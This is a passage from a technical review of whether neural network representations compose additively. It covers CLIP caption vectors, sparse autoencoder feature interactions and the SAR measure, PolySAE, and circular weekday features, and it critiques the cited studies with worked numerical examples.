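The table doesn't support their conclusion that compositionality increases steadily with training, since the amount of the gap closed hardly changes after 20,000 steps. They also say that the untrained network's vectors don't capture conceptual relationships, because its two cosine similarities are the same. But its Hits@5 is 0.44, compared with 0.04 for shuffled labels, and a million steps of training didn't raise it. The untrained network probably scores this high because requests with the same labels share words, and even a network with random weights gives similar vectors to similar inputs.

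The results for SBERT's layers suggest the same. The gap closed rises from 0.49 at layer 0 to 0.66 at layer 5 and falls to 0.56 at the last layer, but Hits@5 is 0.59 at both layer 0 and the last layer. Layer 0 presumably contains the word vectors before the transformer processes them. If so, an average of unprocessed word vectors identifies the combination as often as the finished sentence vector does.

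For film viewers, the attributes were gender and age group, and the vectors came from a model trained only on their ratings. Guo and colleagues averaged the vectors of 6,040 viewers into 14 groups. The predicted group vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the actual ones and identified the right group 94% of the time. For words, they tried to rebuild the word2vec vectors of 278 long words, such as "weightily", from a root and its suffixes. The cosine similarity was 0.44, and the squared error was 39.85, only modestly below 43.91, the lowest error from 100 shuffles. They acknowledge that this reconstruction misses a good deal of information.

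Cosine similarity was highest for averages of about 430 viewers, lower for averages of about 27 sentences, and lowest for single words. Averaging may not be the reason, since the three kinds of data differ in many other ways. One could check by repeating the sentence test with one sentence per combination.

Guo and colleagues list several possible reasons for the remaining errors. The parts may interact, the labels may be incomplete, or the labels may overlap, as when a theatre's name reveals its location. A large error doesn't show which of these caused it.

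### Adding captions in CLIP

In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) studied the text vectors of CLIP, which maps images and captions into the same space and matches them by cosine similarity. They call a set of caption vectors decomposable if each is a sum of one vector per part, which is the additive condition. Averaging gives the closest decomposable approximation. The vector for "green", which they call an "ideal word", is the average vector of all captions with "green" minus the average vector of all captions. It needn't resemble CLIP's vector for the word "green" on its own.

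They tested ideal words by using them to label photographs from two datasets, one of objects in various states and one of shoes. The usual method compares each photograph with a caption for every pair of attribute and object, which takes 28,175 captions for the first dataset. Ideal words need only 360 vectors. "Real words" are CLIP's own vectors for captions that mention only the attribute or only the object.

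| Vectors | States: pair | States: attribute | States: object | Shoes: pair | Shoes: attribute | Shoes: object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full captions | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| Real words | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| Ideal words | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

On the first dataset, the additive approximation did better than the vectors it approximates, so the interaction between attribute and object hurt performance overall. On the shoe dataset, removing the interaction made it harder to get both labels right.

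Addition was useful in other tasks too. CLIP often confuses land birds with water birds when the background is unusual. Averaging the caption vectors for each type of bird over both backgrounds raised accuracy on the worst group of images from 45% to 65%. To search for photographs of a particular garment, Trager and colleagues took its average image vector, subtracted the average for garments of that type, and added the result to the vector for a caption. This scored 37.0 on a ranking measure, compared with 28.4 for a method that trained a new token for each garment.

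The approximation discards interactions between words, which can affect what an image generator draws. When researchers gave a generator the prompt "a photo of a green house", "house" influenced the meaning of "green", as it does in "greenhouse", which was not the meaning they wanted. When they used the sum of the ideal words for "green" and "house" instead, the generator drew green-coloured houses.

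Trager and colleagues also proved that caption vectors are decomposable exactly when the parts are conditionally independent given any image, according to the probabilities that the model assigns. In other words, how much an image favours "green" over "blue" must not depend on the shape in the caption. This has a consequence for binding. If captions are sums, their match scores for any image satisfy

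$$s(\text{green square}) + s(\text{blue triangle}) = s(\text{green triangle}) + s(\text{blue square}).$$

Suppose the image shows a green square and a blue triangle, and both correct captions score 5. The two incorrect ones must then also score 5 on average, so an exactly additive model can't accept both correct captions and reject both incorrect ones.

CLIP does have trouble with binding. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested it on images of two objects, with a choice between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. Its accuracy on three datasets was 0.56, 0.51 and 0.50, where guessing gives 0.50. Yet linear classifiers identified a given object's attribute with an accuracy of 0.95 to 0.99 when trained on the image vectors alone, and 0.99 or more when trained on the text vectors alone. The classifiers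 were tested on pairs of attribute and object that were absent from their training data.

The random baseline of 0.12 that they quote for two of these datasets makes this result look more impressive than it is, because someone who knows which two colours are present can guess the right one half the time. A better control is the encoder they trained to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, which reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. CLIP scored higher than this control, though only modestly for text, so its vectors do contain binding information. A single linear transformation of the text vectors also improved the matching between images and captions.

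An additive model with colours and shapes as parts gives the same vector to a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere as to one with a blue cube and a red sphere. Any difference between the learned representations of these scenes is therefore part of the error that TRE measures. In CLIP, at least some of this error is information that can be recovered with a linear classifier.

### Does generalisation require addition?

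The strongest theoretical case for additive tests comes from *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026). They consider a fixed network and one linear classifier per attribute, trained on the network's vectors. For attributes with two values, they ask what the vectors must be like for classifiers trained on only some combinations to work on all of them. The classifiers must also give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set they learn from. With two colours and two shapes, a permitted training set is any three of the four objects.

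Uselis and colleagues proved that the vectors must then be additive, and that changes in one attribute must be at right angles to changes in another. They also proved that these two properties are sufficient. The proof relies on gradient descent on the usual classification loss converging to the boundary farthest from both classes.

Addition alone is not enough, as this example shows. Suppose the green square is at (0, 0), the blue square at (0, 2), the green triangle at (2, 2) and the blue triangle at (2, 4). This code is exactly additive, since turning green into blue adds (0, 2) and turning a square into a triangle adds (2, 2). Now suppose we train a colour classifier without the green triangle. To separate the remaining green and blue objects by the widest margin, the classifier calls an object blue if its second number is above 1. The green triangle's second number is 2, so the classifier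 gets it wrong. If changing the shape added (2, 0) instead, at right angles to the change in colour, the green triangle would be at (2, 0) and the classifier would be right.

The tensor product code also fails under these conditions. A colour classifier trained without the blue triangle has no training example whose fourth number is 1, and the best boundary for the other three objects puts the blue triangle on the green side. The code is regular, but a linear classifier can't use this to handle a new combination. If later layers use a representation linearly, an additive test measures something that matters for generalisation.

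The paper's title claims more than the theorem supports. The theorem covers attributes with two values and requires a network to give identical probabilities whichever permitted training set it learns from. A network can generalise well from the one training set it had without meeting this condition. Uselis and colleagues treat the earlier layers of a non-linear classifier as part of the network, so the result applies to the last layer before the answer and does not constrain the layers below. Their framework also leaves out binding, because it describes each input by a single list of attributes.

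They also measured how closely image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families meet the two conditions, using images with controlled attributes. They kept only the directions that the classifiers use and rescaled them so that a few large ones would not dominate. An additive model explained 40% to 60% of the remaining variance, compared with 12% to 42% for the random baseline. Directions for different attributes had an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12 (0 is a right angle), compared with 0.32 for an untrained network.

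Models with a better additive fit also recognised new combinations more accurately, but the two measures are not independent. The researchers computed the fit within the directions chosen by the same classifiers they tested for accuracy, so a classifier that picked up irrelevant directions could lower both. Better-trained models may also do well on both measures for other reasons. In any case, about half of the variance available to these classifiers is not additive.

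### Separating the possible rules

The argument for using addition is that a network can fail the test. The audio network HuBERT failed when the real labels fit its representations no better than shuffled ones. But a failure may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong parts, or that the network combines the right parts in another way, such as by multiplying them.

Scenes with two objects offer a way to tell some of these rules apart. Take the vector for a green square and a blue triangle, and subtract the vector for a green triangle and a blue square. Each rule predicts a different result:

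| Rule | Difference between the two scenes |
|---|---|
| Plain addition | 0 |
| A matrix for each object | $(A - B)(\text{square} - \text{triangle})$ |
| Tensor product | $(\text{green} - \text{blue}) \otimes (\text{square} - \text{triangle})$ |

With a matrix for each object, the colours cancel out, so the difference should be the same for red and yellow objects as for green and blue ones. With a tensor product, the difference should change with the colours. It would also change if the network gave every coloured shape its own arbitrary vector. To distinguish these two cases, the researcher would fit a bilinear rule with short part vectors and use it to predict the difference for coloured shapes left out of the fit. The predictions should be accurate if the network multiplies its parts, but not if its vectors are arbitrary.

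## Do the features found by sparse autoencoders combine by addition?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) writes every activation as a weighted sum of feature vectors by design, so we can't infer from the sum whether the features' effects on the network's behaviour also add up. They may not, because the later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a neuron in the next layer subtracts 1 from its total input and outputs zero if the result is negative. If two features each contribute 1 to that input, either one alone gives an output of 0, while both together give 1, even though the feature vectors themselves add exactly.

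Researchers explain a model's answers by listing the features behind them, and they steer models by adding several feature vectors to an activation. Both practices are safer if the features' separate effects predict their joint effect.

### The SAE Additivity Residual

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, an October preprint, measure how far this prediction fails. For each prompt, they take the 16 most strongly active features at one layer and one token. They keep a subset $S$ of these features and subtract the vectors of the others from the activation $h$:

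$$\tilde h(S) = h - \sum_{i \notin S} z_i d_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its vector. The rest of the activation stays as it was, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The model then continues from $\tilde h(S)$, and they record one number, $g(S)$. This is usually a difference between two logits, the raw scores that the model gives to possible next tokens.

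Next, they fit an additive model with a constant and one effect per feature. The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the share of the variance in $g$ that the best such model leaves unexplained:

$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\text{mean squared error of the best additive model}}{\text{variance of } g}.$$

This is additive TRE divided by the variance, with subsets of features as the inputs and the model's response in place of its representation. Here is the calculation for two features.

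| Features kept | Response | Best additive prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| A | 1 | 1.25 | 0.0625 |
| B | 1 | 1.25 | 0.0625 |
| Both | 3 | 2.75 | 0.0625 |

Calculated as for the four coloured shapes, the interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. The variance of the responses is 1.1875, so the residual is 0.0625/1.1875, or about 5%.

Even with a residual of only 5%, a researcher who tested each feature alone would predict a joint response of 1 + 1 = 2, when the true response is 3. Removing one feature at a time from the full set is no better, because each removal lowers the response by 2, which suggests that removing both would lower it by 4, when it falls by 3. The additive model does well because it is fitted to combinations as well as single features, and its effect of 1.5 per feature is a compromise between 1 and 2. SAR therefore gives the error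 of the best additive description, and effects measured one at a time can do much worse.

With more features, every pair contributes to the numerator. If each feature has an even chance of being kept, a pair's contribution is its average interaction over all settings of the other features, squared and divided by 16. Interactions among three or more features contribute smaller fractions of their squares. Ma and colleagues also define $\text{SAR}_2$, which is what remains once the model can also use pairs of features.

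Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, too many to run for every prompt, so they sample 384, fit the model to 256 and calculate the residual on the other 128. The large number of subsets also avoids the small-grid problem described earlier. With 16 features, an additive model would explain on average about 0.02% of the variance in random responses, compared with two thirds for two features.

### Small residuals, with exceptions

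Ma and colleagues tested 57 combinations of model, layer and task, mostly with Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The median residual over prompts was positive in all 57. The residual is a mean squared error, which can't be negative, so a positive median means little without a control. For their control, a purely linear readout, the residual was zero to about 12 decimal places.

The size of the residuals is more informative. In the main comparison, at one fairly late layer per model, they ranged from 1.5% to 8.2% over six tasks, so fitted single effects explained more than 90% of the variance in every case. The tasks included copying a name, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and recalling a fact. Residuals were larger at earlier layers. For fact recall in Mistral, the residual was 27% at layer 8 and 5.5% at layer 24. An early activation passes through more nonlinear layers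 before the output, which gives its features more opportunities to interact.

To test whether this result depends on the SAE's particular features, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 vectors with 16 mixtures of them that had the same sum and spanned the same space, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The SAE's own features had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 comparisons, though the size of the gap varied a great deal.

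| Model and task | SAE features | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.063 | 0.178 |
| Gemma, copying | 0.041 | 0.083 |
| Gemma, finding the indirect object | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.065 | 0.066 |

This is good evidence that SAE features are not arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the effects of many features add together. The residual is also low when only one feature matters, because the response then has only two values, one with the feature and one without it, and there is no other feature to interact with.

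Suppose the response is the square of the units that remain, and only one of three features affects it, contributing 3 units. With SAE features, the response is 9 when that feature is kept and 0 when it is removed, so a single effect explains it exactly. One of the permitted mixtures splits the 3 units into pieces of −1, 2 and 2. The eight subsets of these pieces retain 0, −1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 4 and 3 units, and the best additive model of their squares leaves 23% of the variance unexplained. Distinguishing the two cases would require counting how many of the 16 features have a sizeable effect on each prompt.

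### What pairs add

A small share of unexplained variance can still matter to someone choosing the best combination of features. Ma and colleagues therefore measured rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual responses on subsets left out of the fit. Adding pairwise terms raised average rank fidelity from 0.978 to 0.996, with improvements in all 18 combinations of model and task. Picking the predicted best subset instead of the true best lowered the response by 2.7% of the full range without pairwise terms and by 0.5% with them.

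The pairwise model has 137 coefficients and the additive one has 17, so some of the improvement could come from flexibility alone. A control model replaced the 120 pairwise terms with 120 randomly chosen three-feature terms. It did worse than the pairwise model in all 18 cases, so the improvement is not due only to the number of coefficients.

The gains were larger for steering. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering features for Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and added 1,024 combinations of them while the model answered 1,400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects. They measured the share of correct answers.

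| Model of the steering effects | Unexplained variance | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 0.64 | 0.587 |
| Single effects and pairs | 0.39 | 0.779 |

An answer is either right or wrong, and this cut-off creates interactions by itself. The result therefore doesn't show that steering features interact ten times as strongly as the features in the other experiments. Suppose two features each add 1 to the right option's score, and the model chooses that option once its score has risen by 1.5. With neither feature, each one alone, and both together, the score rises by 0, 1, 1 and 2, which is exactly additive. But the accuracies are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and an additive model leaves a third of their variance unexplained. Measuring the right option's score instead of accuracy would show how much of the 0.64 comes from the cut-off.

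Results also varied by subject. With pairs included, rank fidelity rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but fell from 0.51 to 0.42 in law and slightly in three other subjects. Each subject had only 100 questions, so one changed answer moved accuracy by a percentage point, and the pairwise model may have fitted some of these jumps.

### What the residual depends on

A SAR value depends on the set of features, the readout and the way features are removed. For number comparison in Gemma-3 1B, the residual rose from 0.046 with 6 features to 0.087 with 20. Removing only half of each feature's contribution lowered the residual in eight of nine settings, as expected of any smooth function, which is closer to linear over a shorter distance. Removing about half of the strongest features at once may produce activations that the model never encounters in ordinary text, so the interactions measured there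 may not occur in normal use.

The exact values are also less stable than the rankings. When Ma and colleagues drew five new samples of subsets for the same prompts, the residual typically varied by about 14% of its value, while rank fidelity varied by less than half a percent.

They fit a new additive model for every prompt, so a feature could raise the response on one prompt and lower it on the next, and still have a residual of zero on both. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied whether a feature's effect is consistent across prompts by looking at how interventions on the feature change the model's logits. They found that few features behave like reusable directions with one consistent effect. Features tied to static information, such as facts, more often had structured effects, but these usually spanned several directions. Features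 for operations that depend on context mostly had diffuse effects.

Ma and colleagues also compared SAR with reconstruction error, the usual measure of an SAE's quality, using six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B. They checked how often the additive model wrongly predicted whether removing a set of features would raise or lower the response. In three tasks, the frequency of these mistakes had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.43 with SAR and −0.11 to −0.01 with reconstruction error, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee additive effects.

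But the comparison favours SAR. The residual and the mistakes come from the same fitted model on the same subsets, so some correlation between them is automatic. Reconstruction error was also unlikely to have much effect, because whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stayed in the activation throughout.

### Adding products to the decoder

SAR leaves the SAE as it is and looks for interactions in the later layers. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, look for them in the activation itself. Their example is "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can give it a feature of its own, which hides its connection to "star" and "coffee", or it can activate those two features, which doesn't distinguish the company from a text that happens to mention stars and coffee. PolySAE keeps the usual encoder but adds products of feature strengths to the reconstruction:

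$$\hat x = b + \sum_i z_i a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k c_{ijk}.$$

The vector $b_{ij}$ contributes only when features $i$ and $j$ are both active, so "star" and "coffee" together can point in a direction that neither has alone.

With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, too many for each to have an independent vector. PolySAE instead compresses the feature strengths into a short list of numbers (64, for example), squares each number and maps the squares back to the activation space. If "star" and "coffee" have strengths $s$ and $c$ and both feed the same number, its square is

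$$(s + c)^2 = s^2 + 2sc + c^2,$$

which contains the product $sc$. For GPT-2 Small this adds about 3% to the number of parameters. It also introduces $s^2$ and $c^2$, so the extra terms can model a single feature whose contribution isn't proportional to its strength, as well as interactions.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with three standard types of SAE on four models of up to two billion parameters. Setting $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to zero turns PolySAE into an ordinary SAE, so a perfectly trained PolySAE should never fit its training data worse than an ordinary SAE does. But PolySAE's squared error was lower in only three of the twelve comparisons, equal in two and higher in seven. The differences were small, and they provide no evidence that activations contain products that a sum of features misses.

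Classifiers that had to recognise a text's topic, language or sentiment from one feature scored about 8 F1 points higher on average with PolySAE than with an ordinary SAE (a perfect F1 score is 100). The lead was smallest for the largest model, Gemma-2-2B, at 0.7 to 4.7 points. With five features, the average lead shrank to about 5.5 points, and the ordinary SAE was 7 points ahead in one of the Gemma comparisons. Part of PolySAE's benefit is therefore that it concentrates information in fewer features.

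They then asked whether the products merely record which features tend to occur together. The strength of a learned interaction correlated at only 0.06 with how often the two features were active together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary SAE's features. The higher figure is unsurprising, since covariance measures how features vary together. The low correlation rules out simple co-occurrence, but random interaction strengths would also have a correlation near zero.

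The content of the pairs provides more direct evidence. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 interactions for how well they matched a concept composed of their two features, and 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9. This figure can't be interpreted without the rate for randomly paired features, because a language model can probably generate a plausible compound for many pairs.

In the steering experiment, Koromilas and colleagues took 27 compound concepts, added the vectors of both features to GPT-2's activations, and checked how highly the model ranked the compound as its next token. Steering with "Canada" and "oil", for example, made GPT-2 continue a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". PolySAE's vectors improved the rank in 230 of 324 cases and worsened it in 3, and they beat an ordinary SAE's vectors for 21 of the 27 concepts. But the researchers added only the sum $a_i + a_j$, without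 the product term. The experiment therefore shows that PolySAE learns better directions for single features, at least for concepts chosen from its own successful examples. Testing the interactions would require adding $b_{ij}$ and comparing the result with the sum.

### Does a part stay the same in different wholes?

TRE assigns "red" a single vector and has to use it to represent every red object. An SAE doesn't have this constraint, so it can represent a shovel with one set of features and a yellow shovel with a largely different set, and still reconstruct both activations well.

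Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether SAE features combine by addition. If the features are reusable parts, the set for "yellow shovel" should be roughly the union of the sets for "yellow" and "shovel". They first checked that an SAE can meet this standard, using artificial activations that were sums of known directions. When two directions were active together, the set of SAE features matched the union of the two separate sets well, with overlap scores typically between 0.8 and 1.

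To test real language models, they wrote 200 sequences that each started with a sentence such as "This is a shovel." and added as many as five adjectives before the noun. They always read the features at the noun. Adding adjectives typically deactivated 20% to 60% of the features that were active for the bare noun, and more adjectives deactivated more features. The pattern was broadly similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

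A TopK SAE has to lose features in this test because it always activates the same number of features, so each new one replaces an old one. The main results come from SAEs without a fixed limit, so this can't fully explain the loss. Absorption, in which a specific feature such as "yellow shovel" activates instead of the general feature "shovel", may also contribute. Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed the same pattern.

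They also found that, in the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun. Around 80% of these had an input close to zero at the layer where they disappeared, which suggests that they had faded rather than been suppressed.

The test may exaggerate the instability. It counts only whether a feature is on or off, so losing a barely active feature counts as much as losing the strongest one. Weighting each feature by its strength would show how much of the noun's vector changed. Some losses are also harmless. For example, a feature marking that a noun directly follows "a" could help a model predict text, but it should turn off when "yellow" comes between them. Replacing "a" with "the" would give a baseline for changes unrelated to the properties of shovels.

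Bolik and colleagues also used the overlap between feature sets to measure how similar two words are. In their main model, this measure recovered human categories such as birds slightly less well than cosine similarity between activations did. Neither measure reliably matched people's judgments of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Features that are easy to label individually therefore don't necessarily form sets that match human concepts.

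### Are SAE features the parts?

The features an SAE learns may not be basic parts, because training rewards it for using few features at a time. If objects come in three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six features, two of which are active for each object. A larger one can learn nine features, one for each combination, so that only one is active per object. "Blue square" is then a single feature, even if the network represents blue and square separately.

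Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that something like this happens in practice. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature vectors of the first to rewrite each one as a sum of a few other vectors. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts found by the meta-SAE resembled the features of smaller SAEs trained directly on the activations.

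Here the features themselves combine by addition, but a readable list of features doesn't show that their sum is complete. "Scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" also describe Max Planck, so whatever distinguishes Einstein must be in the remaining features or in the reconstruction error.

A larger SAE can capture information that a smaller one misses, as well as merging and splitting the smaller one's features. Leask and colleagues moved features one at a time from an SAE with 1,536 features into one with 768, both trained on GPT-2 Small. Features unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so they carried information it lacked. Features similar to existing ones tended to make its reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. Leask and colleagues conclude that no SAE size gives a unique and complete list of basic features, and they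 recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

The choice of dictionary also affects SAR. An interaction between "blue" and "square" counts towards the residual if they are separate features, but not if the SAE has a single feature for "blue square", which already includes it. In the extreme case, an SAE with one feature for every input would have only one feature active at a time, and its residual would be zero. Such an SAE is again a lookup table, so a low SAR is more impressive when the same features recur in many combinations.

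A feature can also be a specific case of a more general one, as "morning" is of "time". In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) built an SAE that arranges its features in a tree, where a child can be active only if its parent is. They found that this condition isn't enough to identify real relationships. One feature for time expressions was weakly active whenever a feature for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" was active, though the two had no meaning in common. They therefore also require the parent's vector to point towards the child's concept, so that parent and child together help to reconstruct it. In such a tree, "morning" is the sum of a general vector and a correction, and the correction need not mean anything by itself.

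### Features that need more than one dimension

Some features may not correspond to single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. They found the circles by grouping SAE features with similar vectors and examining the part of the activation that each group reconstructs.

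Two numbers don't always amount to a two-dimensional feature, so Engels and colleagues define when such a feature is irreducible. No rotation or shift of its axes may split it in either of these ways:

- into two statistically independent parts, as with latitude and longitude in their example;
- into parts that are never active together, as with separate directions for different breeds of dog.

A circle passes both tests. Its two coordinates are not independent, since knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, and most points need both coordinates. Measured data never meet such conditions exactly, so the researchers score how close a feature comes to splitting in each way.

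The models also use the circles. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B calendar arithmetic problems, such as finding the day two days after Monday, and intervened on the models' circular representations. The results support the view that the models use the circle as the unit of calculation in these tasks.

This is partly compatible with the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is still a sum of features, but that some features occupy a plane or a larger space instead of a line. Addition then describes how the weekday feature combines with the other features in the activation, but not how the model gets from one weekday to another.

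If the seven days are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), moving from Monday to Wednesday adds (−1.22, 0.97), while moving from Thursday to Saturday adds (0.68, −1.41), which points in nearly the opposite direction. Adding the same vector to every day therefore can't move each one forward by two days. A rotation by 103 degrees can, and a rotation is multiplication by a matrix.

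An additive test misses this rule completely. Suppose each of the 49 combinations of a starting day and a delay of zero to six days is represented by the resulting day's position on a circle. For any starting day, the seven results are spread evenly around the circle and average to zero, and the same is true for any delay. The best additive model therefore always predicts the centre of the circle and explains none of the variance, whereas with random vectors it would explain a quarter of the variance by chance.

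It is less clear whether the whole circle has meaning or only the seven points on it. Engels and colleagues report that the circle represents time as continuous. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines this using about 50,000 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. Some activations appear to lie between two days, which could mean that the model represents an intermediate time, or that the preceding text has shifted all seven points together. To distinguish these explanations, the study replaces the last word of each excerpt with each of the seven days in turn, then subtracts the average of the seven resulting activations from each one, which removes any shift they share.

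Such features could also affect subset tests like SAR. If an SAE covers the weekday circle with several overlapping directions, removing one of them may leave an activation that corresponds to no day. The measured interactions would then partly reflect how the SAE happened to divide the circle. A researcher could avoid this by keeping or removing the whole plane as one part.
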